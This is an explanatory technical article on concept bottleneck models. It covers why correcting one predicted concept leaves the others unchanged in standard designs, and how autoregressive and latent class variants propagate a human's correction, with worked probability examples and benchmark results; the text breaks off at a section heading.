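# Propagating a human's concept correction to correlated concepts

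## What happens when a person corrects one concept, and when should the others change?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies an input in two stages. It first predicts concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "yellow belly" or "hooked beak" in a photograph of a bird. It then predicts the label, here the species, from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though systems for recognising faces and animals had used the same two stages as early as 2009.

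Since the label depends on the photograph only through the concepts, a person can correct a wrong concept and the model will update its prediction of the species accordingly. The papers call this correction an intervention. In the standard CBM, it changes only the corrected concept and the label. If a birdwatcher tells the model that the breast is yellow, its estimate for the belly doesn't change. Since 2022, several research groups have built models in which a correction also updates the concepts that nobody has corrected, which is called propagation. Propagation is meant to save people work, but it can do harm if the model applies a correlation that fails for the case at hand or spreads a mistake that the person made.

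### From image to concepts to label

In the first stage, the network computes a real-valued score, called a logit, for each concept. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−t) turns each logit t into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. In the second stage, a label predictor, often a single linear layer, predicts the species from the concepts. Training requires images annotated with both the concepts and the label, but the trained model takes only an image as input.

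CBMs differ in what the label predictor receives. A hard bottleneck passes on 0s and 1s. If "yellow breast" has probability 0.5, the model draws a 1 in about half of its samples and a 0 in the rest, then averages the label predictions over the samples. A soft bottleneck passes on the probability itself, or its logit. Soft values can leak, meaning that they carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean. For example, 0.62 for "yellow belly" might come to indicate one species and 0.58 another whose belly is just as yellow. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe how training the label predictor on probabilities improves its label predictions but corrupts the concepts and interferes with corrections.

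Hard bottlenecks close most of that channel but lose some accuracy. The loss was small when Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained hard and soft versions on the same images. Accuracy at identifying bird species was 67.3% for the hard version and 67.5% for the soft one; on small photographs in 100 classes, it was 38.0% and 39.3%. The results in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) look worse for hard CBMs, which start with much lower accuracy than that paper's own models and improve only slowly with the first few corrections.

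*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) introduced a popular variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a number. This vector is a blend of a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, weighted by the concept's probability.

### What the correction itself does

With a hard bottleneck, the person overwrites a 0 with a 1, or the reverse. In a CEM, the correction replaces the blend with the pure "present" or pure "absent" vector. A soft bottleneck that passes on logits is harder to correct, because no finite logit corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values when the concept is present and to the 5th when it is absent. They suspected that this somewhat arbitrary choice weakened their corrections. A version that passed on probabilities, which a person can overwrite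 with 0 or 1, responded better to correction, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version. In all these versions, the edit changes the model's value for the breast, not the bird itself. This distinction matters again for causal designs.

Corrections usually help, sometimes a great deal. Koh and colleagues also trained CBMs to grade knee arthritis from x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But one of their models, trained with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts, got slightly worse when true values replaced its predictions. True values help only if the label predictor has learned to work with them. This limit also applies to propagation, because a better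 estimate for the belly still goes through the same label predictor.

### Why the other concepts stay put

The standard CBM treats the concepts as independent of one another once it has the image. Write x for the image and c for the full list of k concepts. The assumption is then that the probability of any combination is a product:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x)

Suppose a person has supplied the true values c_S for some set S of concepts, and call the remaining ones c_rest. By the definition of conditional probability,

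p(c_rest | x, c_S) = p(c_rest, c_S | x) / p(c_S | x)

Under the product assumption, the numerator contains one factor for every concept and the denominator contains the factors for the concepts in S. The factors for S cancel, leaving p(c_rest | x), the prediction from before the correction. Given the standard model's assumption, leaving the belly prediction unchanged is therefore correct. Changing that behaviour means changing the assumption or adding a component that works around it.

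The product assumption enters through training. A CBM minimises a sum of losses, one per concept, each a negative log-probability. A sum of log-probabilities is the log of a product, so the training objective treats the concepts' joint probability as the product of their individual probabilities. CEMs make the same assumption because they also compute each concept's probability separately, however rich the vectors are.

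The predictions can still be correlated across images, because one network computes both logits and will tend to produce high values for breast and belly on a warbler and low values for both on a crow. But the standard model cannot represent how the two concepts are correlated within a single image when its predictions for that image are uncertain.

Developers accept this because it greatly reduces how many numbers a model needs. A product needs one number per concept, whereas an unrestricted distribution needs one for nearly every combination of concepts, and 112 concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) describes the same tradeoff in neurosymbolic systems, where a program applies logical rules to symbols that a neural network has extracted from an input. Most of these systems also assume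 independence, because it speeds up inference and keeps the number of parameters down. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls the belief that symbols must be independent a misconception, and lists several families of models in which symbols depend on one another directly.

### The breast and the belly

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) motivates propagation with a photograph of a yellow warbler in which the model has missed the concept "primary colour: yellow". When a user corrects this concept, the probability of a yellow crown should also rise, because yellow warblers are yellow all over. The higher crown probability would also push the model further towards the right species. In a standard CBM, correcting the primary colour leaves the crown probability unchanged.

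Invented numbers make the size of the effect easier to see. Take an ambiguous photograph for which these are the right probabilities:

| | Yellow belly | Belly not yellow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Breast not yellow | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before any correction, each concept has probability 0.5. A person confirms that the breast is yellow, which rules out the lower row. The remaining row has a total probability of 0.5, and the case with a yellow belly accounts for 0.4 of it, so the belly's probability rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the person had reported that the breast is not yellow, the belly's probability would have fallen to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

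A standard CBM can match the marginal totals perfectly, but it multiplies them, so every cell gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When a person confirms the breast concept, the probability of the belly concept therefore stays at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

Failing to update a correlated concept also makes the label's probability wrong. Suppose the label predictor names a species exactly when breast and belly are both yellow. With the probabilities in the table, the probability of that species rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when a person confirms that the breast is yellow. In the standard model, it rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the product assumption makes it too low even before the correction.

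When a person confirms the breast concept, the belly's probability rises by the covariance of the two concepts divided by the probability of the confirmed concept. The covariance here is P(both) − P(breast) × P(belly) = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the rise is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. All of these quantities are for this one photograph. The covariance across a whole collection of birds is a different number, and confusing the two leads to the wrong idea of when a correction should spread.

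### Correlated labels are not a sufficient reason

A correction to one concept should change another only if the two remain informative about each other after the model has processed the input. Yellow breasts and yellow bellies, for example, tend to occur together. But if the photograph is sharp and shows the whole underside of the bird, the model has already used the evidence about the belly, and correcting the breast color to yellow adds no information about the belly.

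*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) works out this distinction for classifiers that assign several labels at once. Labels are marginally independent if P(Y) is the product of the separate P(Yᵢ), and conditionally independent given the input x if P(Y | x) is the product of the separate P(Yᵢ | x). Neither property implies the other, and the paper gives a small counterexample for each direction.

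In one construction, the same function of the input gives the probability of each of two labels, which are then drawn independently. If the function gives 0.99 for half of the inputs and 0.01 for the other half, the two labels agree 98% of the time across the data. Yet for an input at 0.99, learning one label leaves the probability of the other at 0.99. A model that used the correlation in the training labels to update the other label would be wrong.

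The opposite case has a single binary input feature. When the feature is 0, the two labels are always equal, and when it is 1, they always differ. Across the data, all four label combinations are equally common, so the labels have zero correlation. But for any given input, one label determines the other. A correlation matrix of the training labels would not show that a correction to one label should change the other.

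Dembczyński and colleagues model each label as a fixed prediction from the input plus an error term, so labels depend on each other given the input exactly when their error terms do. In their example, two labels are each present with probability 0.9 for a given input. If the errors are independent, both labels are present with probability 0.81. If the errors always occur together, that probability is 0.9, and neither label is ever present without the other. If a person then reports that one label is absent, the probability of the other stays at 0.9 when the errors are independent but drops to 0 when they are shared.

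That last case is closer to real corrections than the ambiguous bird, because people mostly correct a model when it is wrong, and a model can be wrong with confidence. Confirming a concept already at 0.9 can't move the others much, but contradicting it can move them a long way. Such a large change is useful if the concepts share errors, but damaging otherwise.

### Where the remaining dependence comes from

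When the input determines every concept, correcting one leaves nothing to propagate to the others. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) state this formally in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. If some function recovers the concepts exactly from the input, the true distribution for that input puts all its probability on one combination of concept values, which a product of separate probabilities can represent without loss.

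Whether correcting one concept should change the others depends on what the network has extracted from the image. A photograph may be clear to an ornithologist while the network's internal representation has lost the detail that matters. The concepts can then be dependent given the representation even though they are independent given the pixels. A better first stage should therefore leave less for propagation to do, and gains measured on small or weak networks may shrink on strong ones.

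The simplest source of leftover dependence is a shared cause that the image doesn't reveal. In Park's example of faces, three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one in four people without, because dressing up leads to both. Among people who are dressed up, three in four wear a necklace whether or not they wear earrings. So a correction about earrings is informative about necklaces only when the model can't determine whether the person is dressed up. For birds, the obvious hidden cause is the species. If the model gives similar probabilities to a yellow species and a grey one, confirming that the breast is yellow makes the yellow species more likely, so the probability of a yellow belly should rise too.

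Visual difficulty can have the same effect. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with part of its view blocked, where the true distribution over concepts no longer factorises. Similarly, if a branch hides a bird's whole underside, the model has little evidence beyond what birds are generally like. Its probabilities should move towards the frequencies in the training data, which makes the ordinary correlation between breasts and bellies relevant. Warm evening light can also link the two, because it can make both look yellow on a bird that isn't. If a person confirms that the breast is yellow, the light becomes a less likely explanation for the belly's colour too. But blur can make two concepts uncertain without making either informative about the other, as when nobody can make out the shape of the beak or the colour of the legs.

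Logic is a third source. In the 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues consider a traffic light that can't be red and green at the same time. A product distribution can't represent evidence split evenly between "only red" and "only green", because it gives "both" the probability P(red) × P(green), which is zero only if one of the lights is certain to be off. A model that assigns 0.5 to each light therefore gives 0.25 to the impossible combination, and after a person confirms red, it still gives green 0.5.

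CBM researchers have partly dealt with this kind of dependence by asking about related concepts together. Many bird concepts are alternative values of one property, such as "red wing" and "black wing". Koh and colleagues group these and assume that the person answers with the wing's true colour. That answer fills in the whole group, so the model needs no propagation to rule out the other colours. In experiments that follow this practice, any benefit from propagation must come from links between groups, such as the link from breast colour to belly colour.

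### Test beds and how to score a correction

The field relies on a few datasets. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts in 28 groups. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and CBM studies commonly use 8 of its 40 attributes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 60,000 small images, with 143 and 892 concepts respectively. The language model GPT-3 proposed the wording of these concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplied the labels. Vandenhirtz and colleagues added a synthetic dataset of 100 concepts, in which they control how the concepts depend on one another.

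Park's measurements on these datasets directly test the independence assumption. Besides accuracy on single concepts, Park computed the negative log-likelihood of each image's full set of concept values, which is high when the model gives the true combination a low probability. On CUB, a hard CBM scored 16.6 and a model that allows concepts to depend on each other scored 1.2, although their accuracy on single concepts was similar (95% and 96%). On CIFAR-10 the scores were 49.4 and 33.2, again with a difference of about one percentage point in concept accuracy. Much of the hard CBM's error is therefore about which concepts occur together. The CUB gap probably overstates how dependent concepts are in practice, because CUB gives all birds of a species the same concept values.

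These experiments seldom involve a person. A program replaces the model's prediction with the dataset's annotation and treats it as the truth. Koh and colleagues called their CUB results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike. On the CIFAR datasets, the corrections in effect come from CLIP. When a body part is not visible in a CUB photograph, Koh and colleagues record the corrected value as 0, whatever the species looks like. If a bird's yellow breast is visible but a branch hides its belly, a model can reasonably predict a yellow belly, but the simulated correction will change that prediction to 0.

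The most common rule for choosing which concept to ask about next is the uncertainty policy, which picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that all the models they compared improved more slowly when the questions came in random order.

Propagation changes which concept this policy asks about next. In the worked example, breast and belly both start at 0.5. After a person confirms the breast, a standard CBM still has the belly at 0.5, so the policy is likely to ask about it next. If the model has moved the belly to 0.8, the policy will ask about a less certain concept instead. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, stress this second benefit: updating related concepts steers the questions towards uncertain concepts that earlier answers gave little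 information about. The same policy may therefore ask different questions about the same photograph when it is used with two different models, so comparing the models measures the choice of questions as well as the updates.

Researchers plot accuracy against the number of corrections in an intervention curve. The curve starts at the accuracy with no corrections and ends at the accuracy when every concept has its annotated value, which is the ceiling on what corrections can achieve with a given label predictor. In experiments by Singhi and colleagues, the ceiling was 93.9% on CUB and below 38% on CelebA, where the eight noisy attributes evidently don't carry enough information.

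The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number, which papers scale differently. Park divides by the length of the horizontal axis, so the AUC is the average accuracy over all steps. Singhi and colleagues report the undivided area, which is 2460.8 for a standard CBM on CUB; dividing by the 28 groups gives an average of about 88%. With either scaling, the AUC does not show where on the curve a gain occurs. Most curves flatten out after many corrections, and the long flat part dilutes differences among the first few corrections, which are the ones that matter to a person with limited patience.

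One reason to propagate corrections is that accuracy rises slowly without it. Even when the uncertainty policy chose what to correct, Singhi and colleagues needed about 13 corrections per image to raise a baseline CBM's accuracy on CUB from about 68% to 90%. Each correction covers a whole group of concepts, so 13 corrections cover nearly half of the groups. They attribute much of this effort to concepts being treated independently, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the same concern, that users may have to correct related concepts one by one.

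Some of the 13 would remain under any model, because some concepts are independent given the photograph and only a person can supply them. An inferred value is also less reliable than a person's answer. In the worked example, propagation spares the person a question about the belly, but at a probability of 0.8 the model will still be wrong about the belly one time in five.

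## How do models that give every combination of concepts a probability use a correction?

A model that gives every combination of concepts a probability handles a correction by dropping the combinations that contradict it and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the earlier table, confirming a yellow breast raised the probability of a yellow belly from 0.5 to 0.8 in this way. This procedure, called exact conditioning, requires no special rule for corrections. It is the standard for judging every design that propagates corrections, because it gives the only update consistent with the model's original probabilities.

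Exact conditioning has two recognisable properties. First, the order of the corrections makes no difference. Confirming the breast and then the crown leaves the belly at the same probability as confirming them in the reverse order. Second, asking about one concept does not change the probability of another on average. Before the person answers, the belly is at 0.5. The two possible answers about the breast are equally likely and would move the belly to 0.8 or 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. If a model's estimate for the belly rises whichever answer the person gives, the model is not conditioning exactly.

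"Exact" only describes the arithmetic. If the model has learned the wrong probabilities, exact conditioning will faithfully produce the wrong update.

The obstacle is size. When a person corrects one of 112 concepts, 2¹¹¹ combinations remain, far too many to add up one by one. So a model needs a compact formula for p(c | x), and the choice of formula decides how easily it can condition on a correction. The autoregressive CBM uses a chain of predictions, and the latent class CBM uses a weighted sum of simple distributions. (Probabilistic circuits, which Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, combine with a causal graph, are another formula that permits exact conditioning.)

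### Predicting the concepts in a chain

Havasi and colleagues introduced the autoregressive CBM in 2022. It puts the concepts in a fixed order and predicts each one from the image and all the concepts before it:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

This formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution, so unlike the product in a standard CBM, it requires no assumptions about the concepts. The worked example uses three probabilities: 0.5 that the breast is yellow, 0.8 that the belly is yellow if the breast is, and 0.2 that the belly is yellow if the breast isn't. Multiplying them out gives all four cells of the table.

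The idea comes from classifier chains, a method for assigning several labels to one input. According to the review *Classifier Chains* (2019), the original method follows a single greedy path, choosing the more likely value of each label before moving to the next. This can miss the most probable combination. Suppose the first concept is present with probability 0.6. If it is present, the second concept has a 0.5 probability of being present, and if it is absent, the second is certainly present. The greedy path ends at a combination with probability 0.3, although the combination with the first concept absent and the second present has probability 0.4. The autoregressive CBM avoids this problem by following many random paths.

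Each concept has its own small two-layer network. For CUB, this network takes as input the output of a large image network and the values of the earlier concepts. During training, the dataset supplies those earlier values, so the model doesn't have to sample them. The label predictor trains separately on the annotated concepts.

At test time nobody supplies the earlier values, so the model has to generate them. It draws a 0 or 1 for the first concept, feeds the result to the second network, draws again, and continues to the end of the chain. Havasi and colleagues repeat this 200 times per input and average the label predictions. An unlucky early draw affects all the later draws in that sample. This is intended, because if the breast comes out yellow in one sample, the belly should usually come out yellow in the same sample.

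The design assumes that a fixed order is good enough. In theory, any order gives the same distribution. In practice, *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classifier Chains* (2026) notes, order matters because the networks only approximate the true conditional probabilities. Some orders may also be easier to learn than others. The order also affects what happens when somebody makes a correction.

### Why a correction travels forwards more easily than backwards

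Suppose the breast comes before the belly in the chain. If a person confirms that the breast is yellow, the model sets that concept to 1 and feeds the value to the belly's network, which returns 0.8. This is exact conditioning and takes no extra computation.

If the person confirms the belly instead, the model has no network that predicts the breast from it, because it has learned only the belly given the breast. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2022) describes this as a general limit of such models, which condition efficiently only on variables at the start of the order and define every other conditional probability only implicitly, through Bayes' rule. Applying Bayes' rule is easy with two concepts, but a correction at position 80 would require summing over every combination of the 79 concepts before it.

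Havasi and colleagues estimate the answer by importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a convenient distribution and weighting them to make up for its being the wrong one. For each sample, the model starts with a weight of 1 and goes through the chain in order:

1. At a concept that nobody has corrected, it draws a value as usual and leaves the weight alone.
2. At a corrected concept, it inserts the person's value and multiplies the weight by the probability that the chain gave this value, based on what it had drawn so far.

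It then averages the label predictions in proportion to the weights. When the person has confirmed a yellow belly, 200 samples should come out roughly like this:

| Breast (drawn) | Belly (set by the person) | Number of samples | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Yellow | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Not yellow | Yellow | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

The correction doesn't change how the breast is sampled, so half of the samples still have a breast that isn't yellow. Those samples get less weight because they make the person's answer unlikely. Samples with a yellow breast hold 80 of the 100 units of weight, so the probability of a yellow breast rises to 0.8, which is the exact answer. If a third concept such as the crown comes after the belly, its network receives the corrected belly as input.

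An earlier paper, *Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks* (2013), describes the same procedure for networks of linked variables. The procedure samples the unobserved variables from their prior distribution, then weights each sample by how probable it makes the evidence. It has a well-known weakness. *AIS-BN* (2011), which develops an improved sampler, reports that convergence can be very slow when the evidence is very unlikely.

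For a CBM, evidence is unlikely when a person contradicts a confident model, which is the case that matters most. Suppose the model gives a yellow breast a probability of only 0.001, and the belly is yellow with probability 0.9 if the breast is, and 0.0001 otherwise. A person now reports a yellow belly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a yellow breast should rise to 0.9. But the model still samples the breast color from the old distribution, so about 82% of batches of 200 samples contain no yellow breast. In those batches, the estimated probability of a yellow breast is 0 however the samples are weighted.

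Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the required number of samples is roughly e^D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution after the correction is from the one that supplies the samples. e^D is about 1.2 in the easy example and about 360 in the hard one. Every surprising correction increases D, so the required number of samples can multiply quickly.

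It is less clear how much this hurts in practice. Havasi and colleagues made their corrections in the order of the chain, so their main experiments tested the easy direction. As a check, they trained a second model with the concepts reversed, so that the first corrections fell at the end of the chain. Corrections still worked, but on CUB a slight gap between the two orders appeared at around ten corrected groups, and raising the number of samples from 200 to 1,000 didn't close it. They suspect that one order is easier to learn. These results are reassuring about the sampling, at least for average accuracy on these two datasets, though an average can hide the rare photographs on which the model was confidently wrong.

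One solution is to train a network on many orders at once, so that it can put the corrected concepts first. Shih and colleagues study such any-order models outside CBMs. The network receives a special marker for each unknown variable and learns to predict any variable from any subset of the others. For N variables there are N × 2^(N−1) such predictions, or about 3 × 10³⁵ for the concepts in CUB. A network of limited size can fit individual predictions poorly when it has to learn so many, and Shih and colleagues got better results by training on a smaller set of predictions that is still enough to answer every possible question.

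### What the chain achieved in 2022

Besides CUB, Havasi and colleagues used hospital records of 17,289 patients from the MIMIC-III database. The label is an early warning score from 0 to 15 that summarises how abnormal a patient's vital signs are, and the 22 concepts are findings such as "mild hypotension" and "severe fever". They measured concept accuracy as the share of inputs on which the model gets every concept right.

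| Accuracy before any correction (%) | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score | CUB: all concepts | CUB: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Soft CBM, trained mainly on the label | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |

Very little of the rise from 68.0% to 81.4% on CUB comes from recognising single concepts better. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues later trained both designs on CUB, the chain got 95.3% of individual concepts right and the hard CBM 95.0%. The chain's advantage is that it produces lists of concepts that fit together, which can improve its label accuracy a lot. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a chain and a hard CBM with separately trained stages both got 95.6% of individual concepts right, but the chain identified 76.1% of the species and the hard CBM 64.4%.

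CUB suits the chain, however, because all birds of a species share the same annotations. The training data therefore contain at most 200 different lists of concepts, and the first few concepts in a list nearly determine the rest. In experiments by Vandenhirtz and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where each image has its own concept labels, the advantage disappeared. The chain reached 68.9% label accuracy and a hard CBM reached 69.7%. They attribute this to training the chain's label predictor separately, which is necessary because sampling is slow.

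As Havasi and colleagues supplied the true values of more groups of concepts, the autoregressive CBM had the highest accuracy on both datasets. The hard CBM also improved, but soft CBMs with jointly trained stages rapidly got worse, because each correction erased information that the label predictor relied on.

Propagation may not explain all of the chain's lead after corrections. In the hospital data, Havasi and colleagues generated each concept from a single vital sign and corrected all the concepts of one vital sign together. Because the model receives the vital signs as input, correcting the blood pressure concepts should add little information about heart rate. The chain probably gained more from ruling out impossible combinations within each vital sign, such as mild and moderate fever at once.

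### Explaining the dependence by a hidden class

Park (2026) removed the order altogether. The latent class CBM supposes that each image belongs to one of K hidden classes, each with a typical profile of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body". Nobody labels these classes, and they are not the species. Within a class the concepts are independent, as in a standard CBM, but the model is usually unsure which class applies. That uncertainty links the concepts:

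p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) × Πⱼ pₖⱼ(x)^cⱼ × (1 − pₖⱼ(x))^(1−cⱼ)

Here πₖ(x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k, and pₖⱼ(x) is the probability that x has concept j if it belongs to class k. The exponents make the factor pₖⱼ when the concept is present and 1 − pₖⱼ when it is absent.

To compute pₖⱼ(x), the model takes a logit for concept j from the image, adds a constant bₖⱼ for class k, and applies the sigmoid function. The constants for a class make up its profile and are the same for all images. So the image only changes the weights of the classes and shifts each concept's logit by the same amount in every class.

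This formula makes exact conditioning easy. Let S be the set of corrected concepts, and let Lₖ be the probability of the person's answers under class k, which is the product of the factors for the concepts in S. The joint probability of class k and a complete list of concept values is πₖ × Lₖ × (the factors of the uncorrected concepts).

Next, sum over all possible values of the uncorrected concepts. For the chain, this was the hopeless step. Here the concepts are independent within the class, so the sum of products splits into a product of sums, one for each uncorrected concept. Each of them is pₖⱼ + (1 − pₖⱼ) = 1. All 2¹¹¹ terms collapse, and what remains is

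p(class k, c_S | x) = πₖ × Lₖ

Dividing by the total over all classes gives the new class weights:

πₖ′ = πₖLₖ / (π₁L₁ + … + π_K L_K)

The new probability of any uncorrected concept j is the weighted average of its probabilities in the classes, Σₖ πₖ′ pₖⱼ. A correction shifts weight towards the classes that predicted the person's answers well, and leaves every pₖⱼ unchanged.

Suppose there are two equally likely classes, "yellow" and "grey", and every concept has probability 0.9 in the yellow class and 0.1 in the grey one. Before any correction, the probability that the belly is yellow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After a person confirms that the breast is yellow, the probability of the yellow class becomes (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The probability that the belly is yellow then rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

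Further confirmations add less. If the person also confirms a yellow crown, the probability of the yellow class rises to 0.988 and that of a yellow belly to 0.89. More confirmations can't raise the belly's probability above 0.9, because one in ten birds in the yellow class has a belly that isn't yellow. If the person instead says that the crown is not yellow, the two answers cancel and the belly's probability returns to 0.5. Correcting a concept that is equally common in both classes leaves the other probabilities unchanged, because its factor cancels from the formula.

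How far a correction spreads also depends on how sharp the profiles are. Suppose the model gives the yellow class a probability of 0.99, and the person reports that the breast is not yellow. With profiles of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of a yellow belly falls only from 0.89 to 0.83, because the bird is still most likely a member of the yellow class with an unusual breast. With profiles of 0.999 and 0.001, the same answer lowers it from 0.99 to 0.09, because such an exception is now less likely than a mistake about the class. Both updates are exact. On data like CUB, where concepts never vary within a species, training favours sharp profiles. One answer can then overturn most of the list, which is very useful if the answer is right but can do as much damage if it is wrong.

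These updates don't involve sampling or depend on the order of the concepts. The model samples only when it predicts the label. It draws ten lists of concepts per class, with the corrected values fixed, and averages the predictions using the new weights.

### How restrictive is independence within a class?

A latent class model can represent any distribution over the concepts if it has one class for every combination of them. In practice, it assumes that a manageable number of classes is enough. This is plausible when concepts occur together because of a common cause, like the dressed-up look that links earrings to necklaces in Park's example, and less plausible when one concept follows from others by a rule.

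A latent class model can update exactly and still be less flexible than a chain. Suppose, as an artificial example, that the number of concepts present out of ten is always even, and that all such combinations are equally likely. Each class must fix the value of every concept, because changing one value would make the number odd. A class can therefore represent only one combination, and the model needs 512 classes. A chain needs only one informative prediction, for the last concept given the other nine. Bird concepts seldom follow such rules, so the latent class model loses little there.

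Park tested how many latent classes are enough by varying K with the other settings fixed. With K = 1 the model has no dependence between concepts, so comparing it with larger values of K shows what the latent classes contribute.

| Number of classes | CIFAR-10: negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-10: AUC (%) | CIFAR-100: negative log-likelihood | CIFAR-100: AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 83.0 | 304.7 | 44.8 |
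| 10 | 36.3 | 84.0 | 245.9 | 48.9 |
| 50 | 34.3 | 84.0 | 233.1 | 50.7 |
| 200 | 33.2 | 84.5 | 224.7 | 51.2 |

Modeling the dependence between concepts raises average accuracy over the intervention curve by about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than six on CIFAR-100, where each correction can inform many more concepts. Before any correction, it already raises label accuracy from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.8% to 40.2% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, this initial gain is larger than the average gain over the curve, so better initial predictions may account for much of the improvement.

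For the main experiments, Park chose K from 10, 50 and 200 by label accuracy on held-out images, before any corrections. This may not select the K that gives the best updates after a correction. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to K, and choosing K automatically remains future work.

### Finding the classes

Training from random starting values can work poorly when there are many classes. Park therefore first sorts the training images into K groups using only their concept annotations, not their pixels or labels. The sorting uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm that alternates between two steps. EM uses the current profiles to compute how probable each group is for each image, then uses those probabilities to recalculate each group's size and how frequent each concept is within it.

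The result then provides the neural network's starting values. Each group's share of the images determines πₖ, and the frequency of concept j in group k determines the constant bₖⱼ. The weights that connect the image to the classes and concepts start near zero, so at first the model gives nearly the same prediction for every image.

Before the model has learned to use the image, it would therefore propagate a correction according to the ordinary correlations in the annotations, which are the wrong ones for a clear photograph. As training proceeds, the model comes to rely mainly on the image. When a photograph clearly shows a yellow bird, πₖ(x) concentrates on one class, leaving little uncertainty for a correction to resolve, so the other concepts barely change. Whether this happens in the right cases depends on whether the model's confidence is justified.

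Training minimises three losses together: one for the label, the exact negative log-likelihood of the annotated concepts, and one that trains the label predictor on the true concepts. The third is included because, after many corrections, the predictor receives concept values that are nearly all correct, which may look unlike the model's own predictions. Without the third loss, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.5% to 82.7%, slightly below the 82.9% that a hard CBM reached with it.

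### What the classes look like, and what they pass on

On CUB, the search allowed up to 200 classes, enough to give each species its own, but the trained model grouped species that look alike. One class that Park examined contains mostly Brewer's Blackbirds (56%), but also Rusty Blackbirds, Groove-billed Anis and a few crows, cowbirds and grackles. These birds come from three families, and all are black all over. Another class groups several gulls with the Laysan Albatross, which has the same white body and dark back. A third contains small brownish-grey birds, including phoebes, flycatchers and the Bank Swallow.

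These are three chosen examples, but they fit what the model is supposed to learn, which is appearance rather than ancestry. Park adds that such a class marks species that are hard to tell apart, where revealing one distinguishing concept is most informative. This is true for predicting the label, but less so for predicting the other concepts. If the model is certain that a bird is in the black class, correcting the shape of its bill may separate a crow from a blackbird, but it won't update the remaining concepts unless it also moves weight to a different class.

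A hidden class could cause leakage by becoming a private code for the label. The hard bottleneck limits this. Park also tested for leakage by shuffling the concept annotations among the training images, which preserves the correlations between concepts but makes the annotations useless for predicting the label. The latent class model stayed at or near chance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when retrained on the shuffled annotations. A label-free CBM, which passes on continuous concept scores, still reached 65% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%.

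Park tested whether the updates improve predictions for the uncorrected concepts, using a frozen CLIP network and revealing 20 random concepts of each CIFAR-10 image. AUROC is the chance that a concept that is present gets a higher predicted probability than one that is absent. On the concepts still hidden, the latent class model had an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.945 for a hard CBM, which makes no updates.

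Exact conditioning stopped helping in a variation on this experiment, in which Park deleted 97% of the concept annotations before training. This left little data for learning how concepts depend on each other. The latent class model still ranked the hidden concepts better than the hard CBM, at 0.933 to 0.920. But 50 corrections in random order lowered its label accuracy slightly, from 87.9% to 87.5%, while the hard CBM's rose from 87.4% to 88.5%. The latent class model's accuracy fell even though the update was exact and the person's answers matched the annotations. Since the ranking held up, the cause may be that the probabilities moved too far or that the label predictor learned from too few true lists.

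### Adding latent classes to concept embeddings

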